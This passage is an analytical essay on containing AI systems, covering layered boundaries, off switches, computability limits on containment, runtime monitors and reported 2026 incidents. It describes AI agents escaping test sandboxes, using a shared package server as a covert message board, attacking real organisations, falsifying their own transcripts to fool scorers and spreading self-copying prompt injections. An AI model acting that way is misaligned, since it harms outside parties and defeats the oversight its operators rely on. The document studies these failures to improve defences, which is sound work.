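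His remark about partial safety goes too far, though. Suppose a boundary has a 1% chance of a final failure each year. The risk is about 2% over two years and 63% over a century. With a 10% chance each year, the risk is 19% over two years and close to certainty over a century. The difference matters to anyone who needs the boundary for only two years. Over a century, both boundaries would probably fail, and the yearly risk would probably rise as the AI inside improved. The sceptics therefore have a much stronger case for saying that a boundary can't be a permanent solution than for treating all imperfect boundaries alike.

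### How many people share the doubt

Yampolskiy writes that it is "generally agreed" that capability control is at best a temporary measure. He cites only one work for this, the same one he credits with dividing control methods into capability and motivation. Bloom and Multicore also describe long-term boxing as unlikely to work, without saying who thinks so. Neither statement measures opinion among computer scientists, so the doubt depends on the named people who have argued for it and the quality of their arguments.

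Specialists seem divided in their reactions to the incidents of 2026. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall (2026) reports that some security experts think the incidents call for tighter oversight, not panic. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that AI safety researchers have largely seen the incidents as a crisis for alignment, and offer a middle position between the two communities.

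People who doubt that confinement can last may still work on it. Yampolskiy, one of the three researchers who drew up the 2016 requirements for a container, hopes that a good confinement protocol will give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution.

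## The case for boundaries as one layer among several

Many people who want boundaries accept much of the sceptics' case. They expect any boundary to fail occasionally, but still want one because it prevents some accidents and limits the damage from others. Bostrom likewise recommended capability control as a supplement to shaping an AI's motives.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, similarly separates an AI's motives from its options. Developers can remove its options for going rogue or make them less likely to succeed. They can also make good behaviour more attractive by the AI's own standards.

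An imperfect boundary can change what an AI chooses to do. Suppose an AI values a successful escape at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 20. It gains by trying only if its chance of success is above 20%. A boundary that lowers the chance from 50% to 10% removes the reason to try, even though one attempt in ten would still succeed. This works only if the AI weighs its chances and estimates them roughly correctly. Carlsmith thinks the main difficulty is that an advanced AI might find strategies for gaining power that no human would have thought of, and designers can't deliberately block those.

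### A place to test an AI before trusting it

In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues agreed with Vinge that containment is not a long-term solution. They wanted to use it to develop and test systems with more robust safety properties. One such property is value learning, where an AI learns what people value and tries to further it. Another is corrigibility, where the AI helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least doesn't resist. An AI with both properties would not need a container. But developers seldom get software right on the first attempt, so they need a container for the versions that don't work yet.

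A container used for testing has to hold only until the tests are finished, which is much easier than holding forever. How much easier depends on how fast the AI improves. If its abilities grow gradually, developers can learn from each experiment and strengthen the container before the next. Babcock and colleagues contrast this with a "hard takeoff", in which an AI greatly improves its own abilities in a short time. A container that was strong enough at the start of a test might then be too weak by the end.

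Critical flaws had been found in the previous two years in every major sandbox and virtual machine system they checked, at a rate that suggested many more remained. They saw no reason to think any of these systems would ever withstand an intelligence greater than a human's. They therefore wanted a container's layers to work in different ways, instead of relying on any single product.

### The arithmetic of layers

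Suppose a container has three layers, and each lets through one attempt in 100. If the layers fail independently, getting past one makes it no easier to get past the next. The chance that an attempt gets past all three is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Even after 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one escape is only about 0.1%.

Now suppose the layers share a flaw that lets an attempt through all three once in 1,000. The chance of at least one escape in 1,000 independent attempts is

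1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. A fourth layer with the same flaw would barely change this figure.

It is doubtful that the layers fail independently. Three sandboxes on one machine may depend on the same kernel, and two different hypervisors may run on the same faulty chip. One engineer can also misconfigure every layer. Babcock and colleagues asked for dissimilar mechanisms to reduce these overlaps.

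Even dissimilar layers face the same attacker, and a skilled one threatens them all at once. Suppose a developer tests ten systems. Nine can't get past any layer, and the tenth gets past each layer once in ten attempts. Averaged over all ten systems, each layer fails once in 100 attempts, but all three fail together once in 10,000. That is a hundred times the rate obtained by multiplying the three layers' average failure rates, and every one of those joint failures involves the most capable system.

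The attempts may not be independent either. An AI can learn from each failure, and copies that manage to exchange messages can avoid repeating one another's mistakes.

An alarm can help more than another boundary. If a detector catches one in 100 attempts to exploit the shared flaw, and operators stop the system at the first alarm, each attempt is ten times as likely to trigger a shutdown as to succeed. The chance that the AI gets out before it is stopped is then about one in 11, or 9%, compared with 63% without the alarm. This also assumes that the flaw doesn't disable the detector.

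### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle ground

In September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published an essay that makes the fullest recent argument for imperfect control. They describe two communities that drew opposite lessons from the incidents. Security practitioners mostly blamed the companies for neglecting basic precautions and saw no milestone in what AI could do. AI safety researchers expected agents to learn to hide their reasoning, which would make alignment harder and such incidents more common and more damaging.

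Kapoor and Narayanan largely agree with the practitioners about the past. They think OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. They are more worried about the future, because they don't believe thirty-year-old security methods will be enough for more capable agents. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up if companies and governments invest in it. They use "control" to mean security for AI agents in general, including boundaries.

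They also reject the assumption, which they attribute to AI safety researchers, that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. They would instead identify specific dangers and build defences against each. Cyberattacks are the urgent case because agents can carry them out autonomously, and biological and military risks need their own defences. The boundary around an AI is then one layer of defence, and the security of everything outside it is another. An agent that escapes can do less harm if other companies have already fixed the flaws it would look for.

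Kapoor and Narayanan argue that additional effort will probably achieve more if it goes into control than into alignment. Their main reason is that companies have neglected control techniques that were already available, so large gains remain. A person could accept this argument and still think alignment matters more overall.

Their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), gives a further reason. It argued that training models to refuse harmful requests will always be brittle, because whether a request is harmful often depends on context the model lacks. For example, someone might ask the online shop's agent to email a customer about new bank details. The email may be routine or part of a fraud, and its wording could be identical in both cases. A rule outside the model can require a second person to confirm any change of bank details, whatever the email's wording. This argument is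 strong for misuse by people but weaker for an AI that pursues its own aims, because the model may know that its operators would forbid what it is doing.

The neglect argument will also weaken as companies adopt the cheap, well-known measures. Further protection will then need new research, and control may lose its advantage over alignment. It is also easier to identify the precaution that would have stopped a past attack than to choose the precautions that will stop the next one.

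#### What they had got wrong

The 2025 essay described many controls between the extremes of trusting a model's alignment and having a person approve every action. Circuit breakers stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. Fail-safes put it into a safe state when it malfunctions. Designers can also duplicate critical parts, make actions reversible, or have simpler, more reliable AI oversee more capable systems. The essay predicted that companies would adopt such controls mainly because of market forces, since "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense."

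In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also acknowledged paying too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate a model, before most customers use it. They had underestimated how fast AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity because they underplayed "jaggedness", the unevenness of AI's abilities across tasks.

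The errors about companies and about development are connected. Customers can refuse to buy an unreliable product, but that pressure doesn't apply to a model in an internal test. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another company suffered the intrusion. The 2025 essay had itself described this kind of market failure, with examples from mining, meatpacking and steamboats. Companies in those industries competed by cutting safety while other people suffered the consequences, until regulation made the companies bear those consequences themselves.

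#### What they ask for

Kapoor and Narayanan now want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and want policymakers to make this liability clear. It would give a company a reason to secure its tests even when no customer is watching. Liability works less well for a disaster so large that the company couldn't pay for the damage, so it can't be the only incentive.

They propose investment in three areas:

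- research into better ways to control increasingly capable agents;
- work that turns existing research and known techniques into usable tools;
- changes within organisations, so that people actually adopt the tools.

Most of this list is about adoption, which fits their diagnosis that companies failed to use what they already had. They also think standards for how AI companies govern themselves should be a main way to slow frontier AI development to a safer pace.

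#### How far the argument reaches

The 2025 essay's optimism depended on its prediction that AI would not become meaningfully more capable than people working with AI. It also predicted that AI would not be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If both predictions are right, people can manage the gatekeeper problem, and those who maintain a boundary can keep up with the system inside it.

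*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes the essay's thesis that control without alignment is enough and rejects the idea that superintelligence lies "somewhere between meaningless and impossible." AI's rapid progress in cybersecurity supports the critics, because a boundary has to withstand an AI's skill at finding software flaws. But the 2026 argument about the next unit of effort is more modest than the thesis they dispute. Someone who expects superintelligence can still want companies to use the controls they already have while alignment research continues.

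### The off switch as the last layer

If an agent gets past every boundary, its operators can still try to turn it off. This is simple for one program on one computer, but a widely used AI model runs as many copies on many machines, often in several data centres. If a stop command works on each machine 99.9% of the time, independently, the chance that it works on all of 1,000 machines is 37%. Operators can repeat the command or cut the power if they know where every copy is running.

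If an AI agent has had access to the internet, the people trying to stop it may not know everything they need to shut down. The agent could have copied a model's files to computers the model's makers don't control, or started ordinary programs there that keep running after the model stops. Stopping the model also can't reverse a payment or recover stolen data.

An agent can also do a lot before people respond to an alarm. At one request a second, it would make 1,800 requests in the half hour OpenAI allows its staff to assess a serious alarm. Operators may hesitate over an uncertain alarm, because switching off a popular model interrupts the work of everyone who uses it.

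The AI may have its own reasons to keep running, as Russell's coffee-fetching machine does. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved in 2016 that a broad class of learning agents can become indifferent to whether anyone presses their off switch. But an indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the switch working, and could disable it by accident. Designers should therefore put the switch where the agent can't change it, as Guillotine does with its separate cores and wiring.

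California is considering whether to require an off switch by law. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including the "kill switch", as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order directs the state's Government Operations Agency to put recent AI oversight laws into effect faster, according to *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). It does not yet require a shutoff, but it asks experts to consider one alongside independent audits, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* explains.

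The governor's office named four advisers a few days later. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) lists the proposals before them, including one to make companies develop an emergency shutoff for their most advanced models. Another would place independent third parties inside those companies to verify their safety frameworks and assess their safety tests. These two proposals would work best together, because an independent inspector could order a drill, stop a running model without warning, and count the copies still working an hour later.

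### False confidence and missed warnings

Imperfect layers could make things worse if people trust them too much. Suppose a company's agent has a 1% chance of a failure that would cost $100,000, so the expected loss is $1,000. A new boundary cuts the chance to 0.1%. Reassured, the company connects the agent to systems where a failure would cost $2 million. The expected loss is now $2,000, double what it was before.

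The worry is realistic, because Anthropic has widened Claude's access as failures have become less likely. For a company that profits from the agent's work, the extra access may be worth the risk, but outsiders who would suffer from a failure don't share the profit.

But withholding boundaries would not necessarily make people more careful. Most of the coding-agent users in Prasakis's informal survey used their agents without a sandbox. A better remedy is to base an agent's access on what would happen if its boundary failed. Liability would push companies to do this, because they would have to pay for losses to outsiders.

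Some critics go further and argue that partial controls, which stop today's models but would fail on later ones, are harmful. GabrielKS summarised their argument in *The Warning Shot vs. Doom Balance Is Better for White-Box Control* (November 2026). They reason that today's models pose a low risk of catastrophe and later ones will pose a higher risk, so partial controls prevent the small accidents that would alert society to the larger danger. On this argument, it would have been bad if stronger controls had prevented the Hugging Face incident, which did fairly little damage and gave an effective warning.

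Tolerating small break-ins by AI agents so that the public learns from them would leave outsiders to bear the harm, and nobody can guarantee that the next accident will also be small. A boundary that blocks and records an attempted escape can also provide a warning, since developers learn what the agent tried without anyone being harmed. The public would probably take less notice of a blocked attempt than of a real break-in, and may never hear of it unless the company has to publish the record.

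Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents' behaviour became widely known while they were still far from able to cause serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely even though the damage was small. This is good evidence that society can get warnings before a catastrophe, but the warnings depend partly on the agents' clumsiness. If later agents learn to hide what they do, public accidents and records of blocked attempts could both become rarer while the danger grows.

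## Does computability theory rule containment out?

Defenders of imperfect boundaries attribute the imperfections to engineering problems, such as shared flaws, careless operators and neglected precautions. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argued instead, in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle, because of limits on what any program can compute. The argument dates back to a 2016 preprint of the same title. Unlike most of the sceptics' case, it is a proof, so readers can check exactly what it establishes.

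### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that counts down from ten to zero, and others run forever, such as one that counts up from ten until it reaches zero. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish.

Suppose someone had written a program, Halt(T, I), that always answers correctly whether program T stops when given input I. A programmer could then build a second program, G, that takes the code of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program stops when given its own code as input. If Halt answers yes, G loops forever. If Halt answers no, G stops. When G is given its own code, it therefore loops forever if Halt answers that it stops, and stops if Halt answers that it doesn't. Halt is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

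A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly in a finite time. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop, is undecidable. Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but waiting can't confirm that a program will never stop, because one that is still running after a year may stop a second later.

### From halting to harm

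Alfonseca and colleagues assume, in the engineers' favor, that people can state in a programming language exactly what counts as harm to humans. They define two functions. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running program R on input D would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) calls Harm, disables the program if the result is TRUE, and lets it run if FALSE.

To show that nobody can write Harm, they use a third program, HaltHarm(T, I), which has two steps:

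1. Run T on I, with no connection to the outside world.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

The first step can't hurt anyone, because T is isolated, and HaltHarm reaches the second step only if the first one finishes. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T stops on I, and a correct Harm would have to satisfy

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE if and only if T stops on I.

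Running Harm on HaltHarm would solve the halting problem for any program T and input I. Turing proved that impossible, so Harm can't exist. Control can't exist either, because whether it disabled or allowed HaltHarm would also reveal whether T halts on I.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a short program that no one can currently certify as harmless. It checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted. It would pass any practical test, because nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸.

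### The step to superintelligence

So far the proof concerns programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues treat both the AI and the world it responds to as having unlimited complexity. They therefore assume that the AI's program, R, can simulate any other program, and that its input, D, covers everything such a simulation could be given. They also require R's language to contain at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable.

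Every general-purpose programming language can simulate any program, so this ability is not special to superintelligence. An AI could have it and never call the harmful operation. Such an AI would satisfy the assumption as written, but the correct answer to Harm(R, D) would be FALSE for every D. The proof applies to a particular AI only if that AI would do harm whenever some arbitrary calculation finished, for instance because it obeys any instruction it reads. The corollary is also weaker than the paper's title, since it rules out only a single algorithm that handles every instance of the problem. Yampolskiy, who also thinks confinement will fail, noted that the proof succeeds "only for arbitrary programs".

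Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem of 1953, which extends Turing's result from whether a program stops to almost any question about what it computes. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no program can decide for every program whether it has that behaviour, even if the behaviour is as simple as ever printing the letter X. The theorem doesn't cover questions about how the code is written, such as whether a program is under a hundred lines long or contains a particular command, which a checker can easily answer.

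"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" also argues from Rice's theorem that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived, because no general test can detect one. This result has the same limit as the first. It rules out a test that works on every possible program, but a developer needs only good evidence about the one they have built.

### Proofs about one program

A question can be undecidable across all programs and still have a provable answer for a particular one. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, describe the usual way to prove that a program avoids a forbidden outcome. (In logic, Π₁ labels claims that every case passes a check, and Σ₁ labels claims that at least one does.) The prover looks for an invariant, a property that holds when the program starts, still holds after every step, and rules out the forbidden outcome.

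Suppose the online shop's runtime must never let the agent spend more than $20. The invariant is that the total spent so far is at most $20. It holds at the start, when the total is zero. It still holds after every step, because the runtime refuses any payment that would take the total above $20. And it rules out overspending. These three checks cover infinitely many sequences of requests without running any of them. They are also a counterexample to a claim Alfonseca and colleagues make in passing, that anyone who wants to predict a program's harm has to simulate it in isolation.

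Some safe programs cannot be proved safe, so Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design a system so that they can prove it safe before deploying it. They add that a proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it. Lean, a widely used proof checker, recently needed fixes for flaws that AI had found. An OpenAI agent had used one of these flaws to make Lean accept two "proofs" of a false statement.

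Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of such questions with "busy beavers", tiny abstract machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. When the paper appeared, the case of machines with five internal states was still open because about 40 of them seemed to run forever but nobody had proved that they did. An online collaboration settled that case in 2024 with a machine-checked proof. The general problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can identify every busy beaver, and larger machines will need increasingly complicated methods. Alfonseca and colleagues reasonably infer that a superintelligence would be far harder to inspect than a busy beaver. This is a good reason to prove things about the boundary, which can be small, rather than about the AI.

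### Refusing whatever nobody can clear

Control has to disable every harmful program and also allow every harmless one. The second demand is what makes it impossible, since a gatekeeper that refused everything would prevent all harm and would be trivial to write. Real gatekeepers can work between these extremes. Pérez-Acle describes the range with three sets. O contains the programs the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, A the ones it does admit, and P all the harmless ones. The gatekeeper does its job if

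O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

which means that it admits everything it must and nothing harmful. It can also refuse any number of harmless programs that nobody needs. If the obligatory programs all have some simple, recognisable form, the gatekeeper can check for that form. An existing example is the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel. It admits only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest.

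Pérez-Acle also shows that for any checker that never approves a harmful program, one can write a harmless program of about the checker's own length that the checker fails to approve. The program runs the checker on its own code and does something forbidden if the checker approves it. A sound checker never approves it, so the program never does the forbidden thing and is harmless. The checker fails to approve infinitely many harmless programs, though few users would have a use for this one.

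Pérez-Acle drew 2.2 million programs at random, each with 4 to 24 instructions, and found that about 1.6% did something forbidden. A test that watched each program for eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, but a test of 128 steps caught them all. He concludes that the obstruction comes from programs built to defeat such tests rather than from typical ones.

A capable AI that writes programs could deliberately make them hard to check. A gatekeeper that approves any program that passes a test would let through one that waits until the test is over to do harm, while a gatekeeper that refuses any program it can't prove safe would reject it. The undecidability result is therefore a strong argument for refusing programs by default, but only a weak one against having a gatekeeper.

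### Whether restricted programs would be useless

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the reply that developers could restrict the programs. They acknowledge that formal verification works for narrow classes of programs and that engineers use it in safety-critical work such as train scheduling. But they write that this approach "cannot be useful to the containment of superintelligence", because machines that help with epidemics, poverty and climate change would need general programming languages, powerful sensors and the state of the world as their input.

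This is a good objection to verifying the AI, but developers can restrict the boundary instead, as containment verification does. The shop's runtime can accept only five kinds of request while the AI behind it reasons about anything in any language. The objection still has some force for jobs such as running a power grid, where a boundary simple enough to verify might block the work. The AI would then be less useful, but the halting problem doesn't determine how much less.

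The paper's discussion is more cautious than its title. People run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident, for practical purposes, that none will start a nuclear war. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this "practical safety" extends to superintelligence, but they concede that computability theory can't settle the matter. They conclude that, in practice, anyone judging whether a machine is harmful must accept an error rate that can be arbitrarily small but never zero, which supporters of layered boundaries already accept.

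### Machines that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) give the most direct published reply in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept the proof for arbitrary AI and propose building systems that are guaranteed to stop. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always stops because it consists of a fixed number of operations such as additions and multiplications. If the input has L bits, a verifier could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs and check every output.

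Checking every possible input would take too long. Even 100 bits, about twelve typed characters, allow roughly 10³⁰ inputs, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the outputs. A second program, the judge, examines each output as it appears and replaces any that it rejects with a harmless one. This works for any model that is certain to stop, and it doesn't require predicting anything about the model, but someone has to write the judge, which Melo and colleagues call the main difficulty. They also point out that an agent loses the guarantee because it runs its model in a loop that may never end. Adding a step counter that forces the loop to stop restores the guarantee. They say these measures make alignment decidable, but don't make it easy to decide or make the AI aligned.

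In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that this does not remove the problem. Checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle but can take an impractical amount of computing. Whether a rule holds for all possible finite systems is again undecidable, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a general AI needs this wider guarantee because it may rewrite itself into a different system. He also proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change.

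These results are a strong reason not to certify a self-improving AI once and rely on the certificate afterwards. They matter much less for a boundary, provided the AI can't rewrite it, because the boundary only has to work on its operators' hardware and stays the same when the AI changes.

A time limit has a similar effect to a finite machine. If every program must end within T steps, anyone can check whether it does something forbidden by running it for T steps in isolation. Pérez-Acle proved that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the checker is wrong unless it runs for about the whole time limit. He tried eight checkers against programs written to defeat them, and only the one that simulated the full run was right every time. An infallible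 prediction therefore takes about as much computation as running the program in a sandbox and blocking any forbidden step.

### What a monitor can enforce

The theory of blocking a program's steps as they happen is two decades older than most of these replies. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider studied monitors that watch a running program and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and operating-system kernels work this way. Such a monitor doesn't analyse the program's code, so it has no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

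Schneider proved that this limits the rules a monitor can enforce. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. Any violation must occur after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later in the run can repair it. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, because they require that some bad thing never happens.

His simplest example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. Suppose the shop applies it to private files only. The monitor then needs two states:

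| Current state | Agent reads a private file | Agent sends a message | Agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing private read | Allow, and change to "private file read" | Allow | Allow |
| Private file read | Allow | Stop the agent | Allow |

The monitor begins in its first state and allows the agent to send an order to a supplier. The agent then reads the customer records, and the monitor changes state. The monitor still allows the agent to run the shop's tests, but stops it when it tries to send another message.

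No program can decide, for every possible agent, whether the agent will ever send a message after reading a private file. Yet this monitor, with one bit of memory, guarantees that the agent won't. Alfonseca and colleagues showed that perfect prediction is impossible, but their result doesn't rule out the monitor, because the monitor doesn't predict what the agent will do.

The two-state machine also closes the gap between separate file and network guards that worried Pittman and colleagues. But it is crude: once the agent has read anything private, it blocks even a harmless delivery notice. *Tether* (2026), which presents a verified engine for enforcing rules on agents, includes an example of a more precise rule, which forbids uploading a file only if the agent copied it from private data and hasn't rewritten it since. This rule is straightforward to enforce when the agent has separate tools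 for writing and copying files, but if the agent has a general shell, the monitor receives only command lines and can only approximate the rule.

### Dangers that fit the form

Many dangers in the shop example fit Schneider's form. The agent might open a file outside its folder, contact a server that isn't on the list, delete a backup or spend more than its limit. Each violation happens at a definite step, and a monitor can catch overspending by keeping a running total.

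A monitor can't precisely enforce a ban on leaking secrets. Suppose the agent may send a supplier either "order today" or "order tomorrow", and chooses between them to reveal one bit of a customer's password. A monitor that sees "order today" can't tell whether anything leaked, because that depends on what the agent would have sent if the password had been different. Schneider points out that monitors said to stop leaks enforce a stricter rule, as the two-state machine does by blocking every message. Lampson's covert channels are hard to stop for the same reason.

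A monitor also can't guarantee that something good eventually happens. The rule "answer every customer eventually" is never broken at a definite step, because an agent that has kept a customer waiting for a week might still answer tomorrow. A monitor can enforce a deadline of 1,000 steps by halting the agent before step 1,001, but it can't enforce a deadline of one hour, because the clock keeps running after the agent stops. This is a serious gap for an AI that controls a power grid or a hospital pump, where doing nothing can kill people.

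The rule "Never send a dishonest email" has the right form, since sending an email is a definite and irreversible step. But Schneider's monitor also needs a test that a program can run at each step, and nobody has a reliable test for dishonesty. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which extends his theory to AI agents, finds the same difficulty in a rule against sending personal information, because only a fallible judge can decide what counts as personal. A monitor can still enforce a substitute rule, such as requiring a second person to approve new bank details, because it can check whether approval was given, although the person who gives it can be fooled.

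All of this assumes that the monitor sees every relevant step, is safe from tampering by the program, and can stop the program in time. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some hidden deep in the system, and that the rule holds only if the monitor counts every one as sending. Kang and Kim conclude that designers who use a sandbox no longer need to prove that the program inside is safe, but rely instead on the claim that every way out passes through the monitor. If they can list all the ways out, they can check that claim directly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out through the package server, which the monitor did not cover.

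## Can the enforcing code withstand a capable attacker?

Schneider's theory assumes a monitor that the program inside can't tamper with. The question of whether real enforcing code is that robust became urgent in 2026, when AI agents attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking skill. Only one of the three best-documented cases involved agents defeating a limit that was actually in force.

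### What failed in each case

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July mainly to learn how their test was scored. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

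Anthropic has disclosed four cases, the last in September, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had opened the connection on purpose. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 test runs took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project.

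| Case | Limit between the agents and the internet | What the case is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One approved server, which had flaws | Whether enforcing software survives an attack |
| Anthropic | None, by mistake | Whether operators check their boundaries, and how models behave without one |
| AISI | None, by choice | How models behave when they have access |

AISI's agents ran inside virtual machines that separated them from the institute's other systems, and nothing got through. But no agent tried to break out, so the case is not evidence that the virtual machines would have stopped an attempt.

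OpenAI's case involved two separate failures. The agents found flaws in the limit on internet access. Almost nothing stopped them from communicating with each other, because the package server they all used was not designed to prevent this. An agent needed only permission to install packages to leave a message.

Nobody stopped the agents quickly in any of the three cases. AISI's security team shut down every run within an hour of noticing strange traffic, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Anthropic's fourth case happened in January, and the company found it only in August, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

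METR also found that OpenAI's agents had studied how to falsify their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check them. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all on a small scale. This figure is approximate, since METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The falsification is a good reason to want logs that the AI can't alter, which the designers of 2016 had asked for.

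### Weak security or misbehaving models

Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents". He concedes that alignment looks much harder to work on than security. If the immediate danger is agents accessing systems they shouldn't, he thinks better security practice may be an easier place to start.

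In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a post for the security vendor Sophos, McKerchar argues that the outcome still depends on security fundamentals known for three decades. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks a freely downloadable model from 2025 could have managed this kind of escape with the right tools. He thinks the escape surprises only people who assumed OpenAI had more secure sandboxes.

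OpenAI's response to rogue agents supports the doubts about software boundaries. Green (2026) recounts in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that an OpenAI team saw an agent posting to a message board in late May and did nothing. The company acted in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the package server. It then rebuilt the server without fixing an operating-system flaw that had been public for weeks. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

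But the agents had first got out by exploiting flaws that were not yet publicly known, which even diligent patching would not have fixed. The remedy for such flaws is to keep complicated, internet-connected servers out of the agents' reach, as OpenAI later did by switching to a stored copy of the web. So the practitioners are right that remedies existed, although this one removes something the agents had been using.

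Existing security practice also developed against human attackers, who work in small groups and have to sleep. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne told Hall that a large, motivated collective of agents will eventually "figure out a way". METR's findings partly support her worry. Dozens or hundreds of agents worked on shared projects to cheat the test, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. They reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last that people will get.

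Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases in July. At the time, the company considered them closer to operational failures than alignment failures. Claude had kept writing that its targets were part of a simulation, and Anthropic took these statements at face value. In September, it withdrew that interpretation and also blamed the models' conduct.

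The new explanation rests partly on an experiment with Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious of the four cases. Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless in pursuing its task and that its reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

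Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI test as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found much the same. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed a similar but weaker pattern.

Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, so the two explanations don't compete. The risk is a product:

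chance of harm = chance that the agent attacks × chance that an attack gets through

In one of Anthropic's simulated replications, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Better conduct alone therefore cuts the risk from 80% to 30%. A boundary that lets through one attack in 100 would alone cut it to 0.8%, and both together would cut it to 0.3%. Anthropic is cautious about applying the simulation results to the real world.

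The important finding for anyone designing a boundary is that the first factor is far from zero. Trying to finish a task, as in the Super Mario example of 2016, was enough to make these models attack whatever stood in the way. None of them needed a hidden plan to escape. AISI (2026) investigated its case as a failure of alignment, but still insists that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs the tests.

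### Isolated agents that share something

Green is a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who describes himself as mostly refereeing other people's arguments. His most relevant point about sandboxes concerns agents that were isolated in separate sandboxes but found they could use a shared store of software packages as a message board. The instructions they left there for one another changed what the recipients did.

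Green sees the two parts of a worm in this. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. One part is a message that hijacks an agent, and the other is an agent that will carry the message to more agents. The message could spread through email or shared documents instead of the package store, and the agents could belong to people who have never met. Researchers at OpenAI have shown that models will pass on prompt injections that copy themselves, although Green knew of none in the wild.

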